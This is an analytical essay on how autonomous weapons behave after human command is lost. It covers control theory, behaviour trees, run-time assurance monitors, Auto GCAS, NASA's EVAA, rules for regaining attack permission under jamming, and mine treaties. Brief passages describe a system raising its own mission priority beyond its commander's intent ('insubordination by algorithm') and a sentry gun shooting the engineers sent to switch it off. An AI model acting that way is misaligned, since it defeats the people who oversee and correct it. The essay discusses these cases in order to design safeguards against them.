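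1. Control over a weapon does not require anyone to supervise it during the attack.
2. People can limit beforehand what the weapon can do, so that its results stay close to what they want.
3. Competent users who know the weapon's limitations can reasonably foresee those results.
4. A weapon used in this way extends its user's will, so the user controls it and is responsible for what it does.

Wood assumes that the people involved are trying to obey the law. He excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, and thinks responsible use will require narrow limits on time and area.

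*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) distinguishes control that designers build in before an engagement from the power to end an engagement under way. Losing the communications link removes only the second. Wood thinks the first can be enough, noting that soldiers already use long-range artillery, fire-and-forget missiles and anti-tank mines. He also opposes the demand by Human Rights Watch and the campaign group Article 36 for human control over "individual attacks". He regards it as a disguised ban that would outlaw many anti-missile defences nobody objects to.

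An artillery crew aims at a particular place, and the shell usually lands within a minute or two. By contrast, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross, stresses that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The study counts the attack as starting when someone activates the weapon, because from then on it endangers anyone in the area who fits its target profile. On that view, a munition that circles for six hours is carrying out a six-hour attack, and its users have a duty throughout to cancel it if the facts change.

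Wood replies that precautions must grow as the gap between launch and impact grows, but that distance in time or space does not by itself remove control. Boulanin and colleagues are fairly close to this view. They insist that decisions at earlier stages can't replace controls at the point of use, but they treat activation as the start of use, and the controls they recommend include limits on time, area and target type. They differ from Wood mostly on supervision, which they expect to remain necessary in practice. Wood's example of mines is a difficult one for his argument, because an anti-tank mine laid exactly where an engineer wanted it may destroy a tractor twenty years later.

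Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp argue in the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop* that if commanders cannot at least turn a weapon off, "they cannot be held responsible for an errant system". They want states to build in a way for a human to step back into the decision. Wood (2024), replying to a paper by Isaac Taylor, argues that someone will almost always be obviously responsible for the decision to deploy. His argument is more convincing than theirs when the commander knew she would have no off switch, because she chose to release the weapon anyway. She is harder to blame if she had good reason to expect a working switch and it failed in a way nobody could foresee. Whether a court could convict her is a separate question.

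Some limits set beforehand are physical. A weapon carrying a single grenade can't bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. Other limits come from choosing the place, time and targets. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration to tell a tank from a car, but can't tell a tank from a bulldozer. Its users could keep it away from building sites and farms, or send it out at night, when farmers are unlikely to be driving. They could also add a camera and require every sensor to agree before the weapon attacks.

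These precautions depend on facts about the area, such as farmers staying at home at night, and those facts can change after launch. Boulanin and colleagues say that the "continuing validity of the user's assumptions" is fundamental to whether an attack is lawful. Wood answers that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air, and that people control their actions but never fully control the outcomes. This is true, but a six-hour patrol leaves far more time for a farmer to start his tractor than a bullet's flight does.

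*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) argues that meaningful human control requires operators to know that a system is reliable and suits its context. This standard is hard to meet when operators can't inspect how the software works. Boulanin and colleagues warn that machine learning can make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict and understand, and that users who don't deeply understand a complex system may struggle when it fails.

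In the journal *Ethics and Armed Forces*, Wood (2024) agrees that users must be competent, and argues that critics go wrong by looking only at how reliable the weapon itself is. The anti-tank weapon's trouble with bulldozers, for example, is harmless where there are none. But he weakens his conclusion by conceding that an unpredictable weapon may break the rule of distinction without being out of control, just as a man who fires blindly into the air controls his rifle while using it criminally. If so, proving that a weapon is under control doesn't prove that anyone may use it. Wood accepts this, and says his argument is not necessarily a case in favour of such weapons.

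The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue that a system is under meaningful human control only if it responds to the moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. They think autonomous weapons can't do this. Wood counters with the example of a thermostat. He sets his office to 72°F in the morning, forgetting that a visiting colleague has a medical condition and needs a warmer room. The thermostat has no information about the colleague, but it is still under Wood's control, and the failure is his.

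Wood contrasts this with software that recommends targets. An officer who approves whatever the software suggests has handed over her judgement, even though she presses the button each time. He thinks she has less real control than someone who carefully plans an off-the-loop attack. This is a fair objection to treating a human in the loop as sufficient.

The thermostat example works because Wood is still around and still wants his office at 72°F. After command ends, a weapon's commander may be gone or may no longer want the attack. If the colonel's order has expired, or she sent a recall that never arrived, an attack doesn't carry out anything she now wants, though she may still be responsible for launching the weapon. Wood's account of control applies only while her authorisation lasts and the facts behind it roughly hold, so the length of that period matters a great deal.

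### How quickly the facts go out of date

A simple calculation, offered purely as an illustration, shows how much time matters. Suppose a commander approves an attack on the basis of several facts: the guns are in the wood, the nearby farm is empty, no ceasefire is in force. Suppose also that these facts stop holding at a constant rate of 0.05 per hour, so that in each hour there is roughly a 5% chance that at least one becomes false, and that none becomes true again later. The chance that they all still hold after *t* hours is then

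P(t) = e^(−0.05t)

This gives a chance of about 90% after 2 hours, 50% after 14 hours, 30% after 24 hours and 3% after 72 hours. A commander who insisted on at least 90% would have to limit the weapon to about two hours.

The weapon may be able to recheck some of these facts itself. Devitt's directive calls for this: the machine would compare what its sensors detect with the information people gave it beforehand. A camera might show whether the guns are still there and whether anyone is in the farmyard, but it can't show whether the two sides signed a ceasefire an hour ago or whether destroying the guns still serves any military purpose.

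Suppose that 0.04 of the hourly rate comes from facts the weapon can check and 0.01 from facts it can't, and that the two groups change independently. The weapon checks immediately before attacking and holds fire if it detects a change. If the check is perfect, only the 0.01 still matters. The last column covers a check that misses a change one time in ten but never reports a change that hasn't happened.

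| Time since approval | Chance the facts hold, with no recheck | After passing a perfect recheck | After passing a recheck that misses 1 change in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 90% | 98% | 97% |
| 24 hours | 30% | 79% | 68% |
| 72 hours | 3% | 49% | 18% |

With a perfect recheck, the commander who wants a 90% chance that all the facts behind an attack are still true can allow about ten and a half hours instead of two. But after three days, that chance falls to about even, even for an attack that passes a perfect check. An imperfect check becomes less reliable over time because more of the situations it examines have changed, so more of the attacks it allows are mistakes. Rechecking also makes the weapon less useful, since a perfect check would stop about 62% of attacks after a day and 94% after three days.

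The facts an order relies on don't change at a constant rate. Farmers go out at dawn, and negotiators may set a ceasefire for midnight. A commander who knows when the farmers go out can do better than the formula by ending the authorisation at five in the morning. She can also rely on facts that change slowly. A ship's missile defence fires only at fast objects heading towards the ship, and the assumptions behind it may hold for weeks, whereas an empty farmyard may not stay empty for the afternoon. Not every change makes an attack unlawful, either, since the guns may have moved a hundred metres and still be a proper target. So no single number of hours suits every weapon.

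### Hiroo Onoda and the order with no end date

In December 1944 the Japanese army sent Hiroo Onoda, a young intelligence officer, to Lubang Island in the Philippines. His orders, which had no end date, were to hinder the enemy and on no account to surrender or take his own life. Japan surrendered in August 1945, and leaflets saying the war was over soon reached Onoda and his three companions. One carried a surrender order from General Yamashita, who had commanded the Japanese forces in the Philippines. The men decided the leaflets were fakes and fought on. By most accounts the group killed about thirty islanders over the years.

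In February 1974 a Japanese traveller, Norio Suzuki, found Onoda alone in the jungle. Onoda told him he would stop fighting only if a superior officer ordered him to. The Japanese government located his former commander, Yoshimi Taniguchi, who had become a bookseller. Taniguchi flew to Lubang in March and read Onoda an order relieving him of duty. Onoda gave up his rifle, 29 years after the war had ended.

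His superiors withdrew the order in 1945, and the message reached him, but he didn't believe it. An order that expired unless someone renewed it would have ended without a message he trusted. But his superiors would have had a reason to refuse him such an order, since they wanted him to hold out until the army returned, however long that took.

Onoda could also recheck the facts, and much better than any weapon can. Search parties left him newspapers and letters from his family, but he dismissed them as enemy tricks. He had reason to be suspicious, because an enemy might forge a surrender order. Engineers who design a weapon to reject fake signals face the same problem. The harder they make it for an enemy to forge a recall, the more likely the weapon is to reject a genuine one that arrives damaged or with an outdated code.

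Taniguchi had no military authority in 1974, because the army in which he had outranked Onoda no longer existed. His order worked because Onoda recognised him, much as a machine might accept a command from anyone with the right password. This turned out well because Taniguchi used his influence to end the fighting, but if he had told Onoda to carry on, Onoda might well have obeyed that too.

One of the four men, Yuichi Akatsu, slipped away from the group in 1949 and surrendered the following year without waiting for an order.

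## How priority among continuing functions is set and changed

A machine that has lost its commander often can't do everything its last order allows. A loitering munition with half an hour of fuel can keep searching for guns or fly back to its own side, but it may not have enough fuel for both. Somebody has to decide beforehand which function wins, and the ranking that records this decision is the system's priority order. Eight functions commonly compete:

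| Function | How it can conflict with the others |
|---|---|
| Navigating | The planned route may lead into a hill, another aircraft or enemy fire. |
| Avoiding collisions | A sharp turn can lose a target or carry the machine across a border. |
| Protecting itself | Hiding may mean radio silence, which stops it relaying data. |
| Sensing | Cameras and radar drain the battery, and radar gives away the machine's position. |
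| Relaying data | Transmitting also uses power and attracts attention. |
| Attacking | A munition that dives into its target can do nothing afterwards. |
| Returning | The fuel reserve for the trip home cuts the search short. |
| Disabling itself | This ends every other function, and an aircraft that does it in flight will crash. |

Ranking a function last does not forbid it. A munition that ranks attacking last will still attack whenever no higher-ranked function has to run, which could be most of the time on a quiet flight. The permission state determines whether attacking is available at all, and the priority order only determines which of the available functions runs.

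Self-protection needs particular care. If a sentry gun is allowed to shoot to protect itself, withdrawing its permission to attack changes very little, and it could shoot the engineers who come to switch it off after the war.

### Fixed rankings and behaviour trees

Underwater survey vehicles need a clear priority order because they spend much of a mission out of reach. Sprague, Özkahraman and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Modularity of AUV Control Systems using Behaviour Trees*, rank what such a vehicle should do:

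1. Keep itself safe, by aborting the mission if it detects a leak or a stuck propeller and by staying clear of obstacles and the seabed.
2. Wait for the operator's clearance before starting certain phases.
3. Keep its tasks up to date with new instructions and sensor data.
4. Finish the mission by surfacing, switching off its instruments and waiting for collection.

They turn this list into a behaviour tree, a technique game programmers invented to control computer-run opponents. Its branches end in conditions to check and actions to take. The software sends a signal from the root down through the branches at a rate the designer chooses, and each branch reports success, failure or "running". A junction called a *fallback* tries its branches from left to right and stops at the first one that succeeds or is still running. A *sequence* also works from left to right, but moves on only when a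 branch succeeds.

The designer uses a fallback to pair each condition with the action to take if it fails. If the leak check finds no leak, the fallback skips the action "drop a weight and surface", and the sequence moves on to the next pair. If the check finds a leak, the vehicle starts to surface and the signal never reaches the survey. The software checks safety first on every cycle, no matter how many survey tasks engineers add later in the sequence.

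In one example, Sprague and colleagues describe a vehicle that springs a leak at depth, marks its mission as aborted and rises. The mission stays aborted even if the leak stops as the water pressure falls, so the vehicle continues to the surface and waits there for collection. They present this as a walk-through of the design and do not report a sea trial.

Their second priority could trap a vehicle after command ends. A vehicle waiting at depth for clearance from a ship that has sunk will keep waiting until some other condition, such as a low battery, makes it move. Behaviour trees can address this with a node that reports failure if its branch takes longer than a set time, but the designer has to think of including it. The right emergency action also depends on the place. Dropping a weight and surfacing works in open water, but a vehicle under an ice shelf needs a more complicated plan.

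The order of branches in a standard behavior tree never changes. *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2020) describes variants that re-sort branches during a mission by each one's usefulness score or estimated chance of success. Re-sorting suits a robot choosing between two routes home. In a weapon, it could put attacking ahead of returning because a target looked easy to hit, so designers would need to limit re-sorting to functions that can't hurt anyone.

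Engineers also need to be able to prove that a behavior tree is safe before using it in critical machines such as autonomous drones, according to *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025). A proof might show that the software can't reach the attack branch while the link is down, but not that the camera has identified a truck correctly, because the tree uses the camera's output without checking it.

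### Dropping the less important tasks

A priority order matters most when power, fuel or working parts run short. Suppose a scout robot parked on a hill has 300 watt-hours of energy left and needs 200 to drive home. Its camera uses 40 watts and its radio relay uses 60. The spare 100 watt-hours will run both for one hour, or the camera alone for two and a half. If sensing ranks higher and the robot turns off the relay, nobody will see the pictures until it gets back. A good ranking has to account for functions that depend on each other.

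Engineers call this approach graceful degradation. Czarnecki and Chamberlain define it in *Graceful Degradation* (2013) as a system's ability to keep working after some critical parts fail, losing function in proportion to the damage. They want armies to design their command systems this way. Their main example is the cruiser USS San Francisco in a night battle off Guadalcanal in November 1942. A direct hit disabled the bridge, and the senior surviving officer moved command to a backup post. When a shell disabled that too, command returned to the bridge, which then took another hit. The ship kept firing throughout, with its guns under local command.

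The gun crews who kept firing were fighting at less than 3,000 metres and could have stopped if the enemy had surrendered. In an unmanned weapon, the same design would preserve the ability to attack, which is the function that most needs supervision. Designers who want an unmanned weapon to degrade gracefully should make attack one of the first functions it loses.

Self-driving cars often hand control to a person when something goes wrong. In *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2025) tested a parcel-delivery vehicle with an onboard monitor that checks whether it still meets its safety requirements. If it doesn't, a remote operator can take over some or all of the driving, and later restores full autonomy. The method depends on a fast, reliable network between the vehicle and the operator, so a weapon that has lost its link needs a fallback that works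 without a connection.

### A simple monitor over a complex controller

A neural network that flies a drone may be too complicated for anyone to prove safe. Run-time assurance adds a much simpler program that engineers can check thoroughly. This program monitors the machine and the commands its main controller is about to send. It lets safe commands through and changes or replaces the others. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the monitor doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so engineers can update the controller without repeating the safety proof.

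In mathematical terms, let *x* be the machine's state, such as its position and speed. Each safety rule becomes a function φᵢ(*x*) that must never fall below zero. The states that obey all the rules form the allowed set:

C_A = { x : φᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every rule i }

A machine in this set may still be unable to avoid breaking the rules later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything but can't stop in time. The monitor therefore uses a smaller safe set, C_S, containing only the states from which the machine can keep obeying the rules indefinitely. When the main controller requests a command u_des, the monitor sends u_act, the closest command to u_des that keeps the machine in the safe set.

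Suppose a drone that can hover must not cross a border. It is *d* metres from the border, flying straight towards it at *v* metres per second, and can slow down by at most *a* metres per second every second. The allowed set requires only that *d* ≥ 0, but the safe set requires

d ≥ v² / 2a

If the drone is flying at 30 metres per second and *a* is 3, the monitor must start braking at least 150 metres before the border.

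Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if the real machine differs significantly from the mathematical model. False sensor readings cause a similar problem. If an enemy fakes the satellite signals, the drone may cross the border while its map shows it on the right side. The rules must also concern things the machine can measure, such as distance to a border. A monitor can keep a weapon inside an area, but it can't judge whether an attack there would be proportionate.

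### The F-16 system that ranks its own task last

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), which covers work on an experimental F-16, notes that the simple monitor can override a person as well as a computer. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, shouted at him three times to pull out of the dive. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took control, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

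Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain and steps in at the last moment. The US Air Force began installing it on F-16s in 2014. By 2023 it had saved 13 pilots in 12 aircraft, according to Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*. Preventing collisions nevertheless comes last in its design criteria. The project manager, Mark Skoog of NASA, gave the order in a set of slides, *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*:

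1. **Do no harm.** Take control only with reasonable certainty that this won't make the situation worse.
2. **Do not impede the pilot.** Avoid unnecessary interventions during the mission.
3. **Prevent collisions.**

The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to open-source versions of the technology, explains this order. The system switches itself off if it can't confirm which way up the aircraft is, because a rescue maneuver might then steer the aircraft into the ground. The second rule exists because pilots disable equipment that keeps interrupting them, and the system can't save anyone once it is off. One pilot in a study that Hobbs and Li cite thought a single mistake would probably make pilots turn it off.

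The first rule could help with weapons, since a weapon with doubtful sensor readings should not attack. But doing nothing can also cause harm. If a ship's missile defence holds fire because one sensor has failed, an incoming missile may hit the crew. Anyone who writes "do no harm" into a weapon has to say whose harm counts and whether harm from inaction is included.

The second rule doesn't transfer as well. Auto GCAS avoids interfering with the mission because there is normally a pilot in the cockpit who knows what he is doing and why. After command ends, the mission is only a stored order that may be out of date, and a rule against interfering with it would block the checks it needs.

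A pilot can also correct the system, which is not possible with a weapon that nobody can reach. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, adapts the same three principles to light civilian aircraft and requires a manual disconnect in case the system activates wrongly.

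### NASA's "Moral Compass"

Auto GCAS deals with one danger, but a drone flying alone has to deal with several at once. Skoog's team at NASA developed the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) to do this. It puts human safety before property, and property before the mission, according to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*. It may let the drone crash to avoid an aircraft with people aboard.

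EVAA uses a separate monitor for each danger, such as hitting the ground, hitting another aircraft or entering forbidden airspace. Skoog explained in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021) that a single monitor for every danger would be as difficult to certify as an artificial intelligence system. But separate monitors can produce conflicting instructions, such as one to turn away from some rocks and another to turn towards them to avoid an aircraft.

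Each monitor calculates a score for how bad the consequences would be if it did not get control. A central function called the Moral Compass gives control to the monitor with the highest score. Despite its name, it does no moral reasoning. The moral choices are in separate "rules of behavior", which determine how much each consequence counts. A regulator or another authority can write these rules.

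In an example with invented numbers, hitting a crewed aircraft carries a penalty of 100, losing the drone 20, entering a no-fly zone 10 and missing a waypoint 1. If a crewed aircraft appears while the drone is flying beside a ridge, the drone will turn away from the aircraft even if that means hitting the ridge.

If an army added an attack function and scored the consequence of failing to destroy an enemy gun at 50, the drone would enter a no-fly zone or destroy itself to make the attack. Giving priority to the function with the highest score makes sense when every function is meant to prevent an accident, but permission to attack needs a separate control that no score can override.

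In *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, Hook and Skoog add a second switch for when the system's own sensors or software become unreliable. The switch is meant to keep the safety monitors working in an emergency. This matters after command ends because damage that cuts the link may also affect other equipment.

The flight evidence is encouraging but limited. In early tests, NASA made route-following, a no-fly zone and ground avoidance compete for control of the aircraft. LeClair and colleagues later used EVAA's ground-avoidance software on a research aircraft for 53 flights, totalling 61.3 hours. The software rarely intervened unnecessarily and avoided the ground in re-creations of real accidents, but the team found "critical deficiencies" in it. Neither set of flights tested a decision to use force. NASA's goals for the project included flying part of a mission with neither a link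 nor a safety pilot, which would be a closer test of what happens after command ends.

### Who may change the order

Several people can influence a priority order, at different times:

| Who | When | What they can reasonably change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | Before the system enters service | Which functions exist, their fixed limits and how the software settles conflicts | They can't foresee every mission. |
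| Legal reviewers | Before the military buys or modifies it | They can object to the conditions for attacking or for regaining permission. | A later update may change what they reviewed. |
| Commander | Before launch | The ranking for this mission, within the fixed limits | Her information will go out of date. |
| Operator | During the mission | The current ranking, and any permission the commander has let the operator control | The operator needs a working link and enough time. |
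| The system itself | At any time | Which of several approved rankings applies | Nobody may be there to notice a mistake. |

Hobbs and Li recommend that people be able to adjust how much risk a system tolerates, because an intervention that is useful on one mission may be a nuisance on another. A commander could reasonably let a drone fly closer to the ground to avoid radar, but she shouldn't be able to use the same setting to let it attack on weaker evidence than the legal reviewers approved.

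A system can switch between rankings without changing its own orders. The Aviation Week interviewer imagined an EVAA aircraft flying from open country into the airspace over Tulsa and loading the city's rules on noise and privacy. People would have approved both sets of rules and the boundary between them. The system would be changing its own orders if its software calculated during a flight that it could destroy more targets by ignoring the boundary, and raised the mission's priority for that reason. In *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, Annett and Giordano (2025) use the term "insubordination by algorithm" for cases where a system does something unforeseen and exceeds its commander's intent. A draft United Nations rule is also aimed at systems that change their own mission parameters.

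Fixed limits can also override the commander, as when a weapon refuses an unlawful command. An article from the University of Southern Denmark on such weapons argues that preventing people from breaking the law is not the same as enabling them to comply with it. A commander who relies on the weapon to refuse may stop exercising her own judgement. This is a good reason not to substitute refusal software for trained commanders. The objection is much weaker once command has ended, because there may be no human judgement left to protect and the fixed limits may be the only restraint that still works.

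After losing contact, a system should be free to give up functions, but not to add new ones or give attacking a higher priority. If it makes a mistake under this rule, it will usually do too little. Defences that protect people from immediate attack need separate treatment, because doing too little can kill those people.

### Synthesised command

Annett and Giordano's 2025 model, which they call synthesised command, varies the software's freedom by function. It requires human approval for attacks but gives software more latitude to collect intelligence and classify sensor data. Designers write the basic logic, operational commanders set the mission's limits, and field supervisors stay in contact so that they can overrule or halt the system. If the link fails, supervisors can no longer intervene, but the designers' and commanders' decisions remain in the software. The approval rule then stops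 the system from attacking, while less dangerous functions can continue.

Annett and Giordano's later work, *Losing the Loop* (2026), gives more weight to decisions people make in advance. It describes five levels of autonomy, from software that only makes recommendations to systems that direct themselves in complex environments. As autonomy increases, people exercise judgement less at the moment of action and more in design, testing and policy. Annett and Giordano would adjust the level of autonomy to the mission and its risks, and require a person's involvement when escalation crosses a set threshold.

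*Synthesized Command & Control*, their May 2026 article in Breaking Defense, goes further and rejects the standard demand that a human approve every lethal action, calling it "as obvious as it is wrong". By the time a human is asked for approval, they argue, the machine may already have positioned forces and ranked the targets, leaving the human with few real choices. They want designers to build the commander's priorities into these earlier decisions. This is a good criticism of approval as the only safeguard, but it doesn't show that approval is useless, since an officer can still refuse an attack on a school even if software chose the options.

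The article represents a system's behaviour as a range of frequencies. Slow-changing parts include the commander's intent and policy limits, and fast-changing parts are reactions to local conditions. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part of the system's activity, A(f), to produce its governed behaviour, S(f). The natural reading is

S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

The formula is hard to apply to a weapon. The article gives no values for the weights and doesn't work through an example mission. A figure caption describes S(f) as supervisory constraints, but the main text describes it as the resulting behaviour. Annett and Giordano also want authority to vary by degree. This makes sense for how closely a drone follows its route, but a weapon either fires or doesn't, so it isn't clear what 60% of the authority to fire would mean.

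According to the caption, influence also shifts from supervisory control to autonomous response as conditions become more dynamic. This shift is sensible for dodging a missile, but if it applied to attacks, jamming could give a weapon more autonomy.

### Withdraw quickly, restore slowly

Oktenli's August 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute takes the opposite approach to uncertain conditions. His rule for a weapon's permissions, "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately", has four parts.

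First, people must state what evidence each kind of action requires. Flying to a holding area might require only a rough position. Attacking might require working sensors that agree, recent data, a reliable identification of the target, and a position inside the authorised area and away from protected sites. A doubtful position can then rule out an attack without preventing the weapon from flying to a holding area.

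Second, the test for regaining a permission must differ from the test for losing it. If a thermostat switched the heating on below 20°C and off above 20°C, tiny changes in temperature would keep turning the boiler on and off. One that switches on at 19°C and off at 21°C avoids this. Engineers call such a gap hysteresis. Without one, a weapon whose evidence hovers around a threshold may keep gaining and losing permission to attack, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping". Before restoring permission, he would require sustained good evidence, independent confirmation, new input from an operator, or some combination of these.

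Third, a restored permission should last only while the evidence that justified it remains valid. Suppose an operator confirms an attack on a particular gun, and the weapon then loses sight of it behind trees. The confirmation shouldn't carry over to a similar vehicle that comes out the other side. Nor should it carry over if the navigation data or the software version changes. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes much the same for software agents. When conditions change, the system works out its authority again from the evidence still valid, and checks any older authorisations before acting on them. It may then regain authority in stages if good evidence keeps coming in.

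Fourth, testers should attack the process that restores permissions. The Pentagon already requires tests under electronic attack, but Oktenli says it has not made the weapon's permission state over time a standard measurement. He wants testers to plot that state while they jam the weapon, feed it false signals and switch the interference on and off. A test that measured only how often the weapon identified targets correctly could miss it briefly regaining permission without good reason.

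How quickly a system should recover depends on what it is regaining. Auto GCAS hands control back as soon as the danger has passed, which makes sense if the pilot is awake and ready to fly. The underwater vehicle with a leak stays in its aborted state until someone collects it, because an interrupted survey matters less than a lost vehicle. Oktenli sets no single waiting time, and says a short-range defence facing a mass attack needs a different rule from a loitering munition near civilians.

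### Would jamming create safe areas?

The obvious objection is still that an enemy could create a sanctuary by jamming continuously. Oktenli refuses to let weapons attack on worse evidence. He also replies that enemies already jam whatever they can, and that full permissions do not defeat the jamming. He relies instead on the reduced set of functions that planners choose before the mission.

Those functions make the sanctuary less safe. A munition that can't attack a gun could record the gun's position and report it when the link returns, and an artillery crew could then decide whether to fire. But a mobile launcher may have left by then, so the enemy still gains something from jamming. Oktenli's rule allows this advantage in order to reduce the risk of a wrongful attack. That trade is reasonable for a munition searching near villages but harder to justify for a gun that protects a ship's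 crew from missiles.

Oktenli also worries that an enemy could switch a jammer on and off to influence when a weapon may attack. Brief bursts can use fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate.

### A timeline with two recovery rules

A hypothetical loitering munition may attack only while it has both a working link and a reliable position. The enemy jams the link at 0 seconds and satellite navigation at 40 seconds. At 90 seconds the munition gets one good position fix, but the next reading, a second later, is bad. At 95 seconds the link returns for three seconds.

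Under a quick rule, one good reading from any source the munition had lost restores its full permission until the next failure. A slow rule requires 60 unbroken seconds of valid link and position data, then an operator's confirmation.

| Time | Event | Permission to attack, quick rule | Permission to attack, slow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Link lost | Off | Off |
| 40 s | Satellite navigation lost | Off | Off |
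| 90 s | One clean position fix | **On** | Off |
| 91 s | Next position reading is bad | Off | Off |
| 95 s | Link returns | **On** | Off |
| 98 s | Link lost again | Off | Off |

Under both rules, the munition can keep flying and watching throughout, using its onboard motion sensors to estimate its position. Under the quick rule, it may also attack for four seconds in total. During the first second, the link is down and nobody can call it off. During the other three, the link works but the munition can't reliably determine whether it is inside the authorised area. If a gun-like object is in view during any of these four seconds, the munition can begin its dive.

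The quick rule would be better if it required a good link and a good position at the same time. The munition would then stay off throughout this timeline, unless its software still treated the position fix taken at 90 seconds as valid at 95 seconds. The evidence rules therefore need to set a maximum age for readings.

The slow rule never restores permission here. If the jamming had stopped for good at 95 seconds, the munition would have completed its 60 seconds at 155 seconds. An operator who then took ten seconds to check the picture could have restored permission at 165 seconds. By then, at 100 kilometres an hour, the munition would have flown about 4.6 kilometres since losing its link and might have missed its target.

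An enemy could also exploit the 60-second requirement. A one-second burst of jamming every minute would keep restarting the count, so a jammer that was on less than 2% of the time could stop the munition from ever regaining permission. Planners could instead require 60 good seconds out of the last 90, which would tolerate short bursts, but they would then have to test whether an enemy could use those gaps to insert false data.

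Requiring 60 seconds of good data makes it less likely that the munition is responding to a brief pause in the jamming. But if a strike killed everyone at headquarters and an automatic transmitter kept running, the link could pass that test with nobody in command. The munition would then stay off only because no operator had confirmed the attack. A surviving operator could also refuse to confirm if a ceasefire had begun. However, the munition cannot check whether the person at the console has the authority to answer. If the colonel's superiors had dismissed her and a crew loyal to her confirmed the attack anyway, it would go ahead.

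## Expiry, recall and self-deactivation

The dismissed colonel's crew can go on confirming attacks because nothing inside the munition ends her authorisation. Designers can bring a weapon's mission to an end in three ways:

- **Expiry:** the authorisation ends by itself after a set time, distance, number of engagements or missed renewal, and the software stops permitting attacks.
- **Recall:** a person sends an order that withdraws the authorisation.
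- **Self-deactivation:** a built-in process makes the weapon harmless without any outside signal, for example when the battery that powers its fuse runs down.

After expiry or recall, the weapon still has a live warhead and someone could authorize it to attack again, whereas after self-deactivation it can't attack, whoever gives the order. Expiry also has to be built into the machine. The colonel's eight o'clock deadline failed because it existed only on paper.

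| How command ends | Expiry | Recall | Self-deactivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enemy jams the link | Works, at the deadline | Fails until the link returns | Works, when the timer or battery runs out |
| The commander dies and her successor lacks the codes | Works, unless an automatic transmitter keeps renewing the authorisation | Fails until the successor gets the codes | Works |
| A ceasefire begins while the link is up | Works, but perhaps hours late | Works at once, if someone remembers the weapon | Works, but often later still |
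| The state collapses | Works, unless somebody keeps renewing the authorisation | Nobody is entitled to send one, though a technician might manage it | Works |
| A dismissed commander's crew keeps the control station | A fixed deadline works, but the crew can keep extending a renewable one | Her successor can't send one | Works, unless the crew can reset it |

Operators can respond to news such as a ceasefire only by recalling a weapon, which requires a working link and a person able to use it. A fixed deadline works without either, but nobody can bring it forward once the link is lost. A weapon therefore needs both a deadline and a means of recall. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes building legal limits into machines, combines the two in a fictional exercise with a search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. If the operators revoke the mission while the drone is out of contact,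 the revocation reaches it only when the link returns. Until then, the drone carries out only manoeuvres within its mission plan, and its authority expires at limits set in advance in the plan.

### Sea mines and the one-hour rule

Governments first agreed on limits of this kind for sea mines. *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) covers mines that explode when a ship touches them. An unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it "ceases to control" it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo once it has missed its target.

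The one-hour limit starts when human control ends, an unusually direct link for a weapons treaty. One of the other two rules takes effect when the weapon leaves its place, and the other when it has used up its one attempt. Designers of loitering munitions can use the same triggers as limits on time, area and number of engagements.

The convention is much weaker on mines that remain anchored. The parties promise only to do their utmost to make these harmless within a limited time. If nobody is watching the mines, the parties must warn shipowners about the danger zone as soon as military needs allow.

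The convention applies only if every country fighting in the war has joined it. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a US Naval War College article, the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907. It also effectively leaves out modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetic field, sound or pressure. According to the article, it has still shaped customary law, the rules that bind states through their general practice.

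Drifting mines were still a danger in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. Iran began laying mines there in March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), though its deputy foreign minister denied it. By April, US officials were suggesting that Iran lacked accurate records of where all its mines were (Chihi, 2026, *Is Iran unable to locate its mines in the Strait of Hormuz?*). If so, Iran could not have removed them all even if it had wanted to. But Tehran later claimed that only it knew where the mines were (Kazianis, 2026, *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear*).

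American forces took about four and a half months to clear the established shipping lanes in the Strait of Hormuz. When they announced the clearance in late August, the Joint Maritime Information Center was still warning of drifting or uncharted mines in and near the lanes, according to Schuler (2026), in *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran's Mines From Strait of Hormuz*. A mine that met the 1907 standard would have become harmless when it broke loose from its mooring.

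### Land mines that disarm themselves

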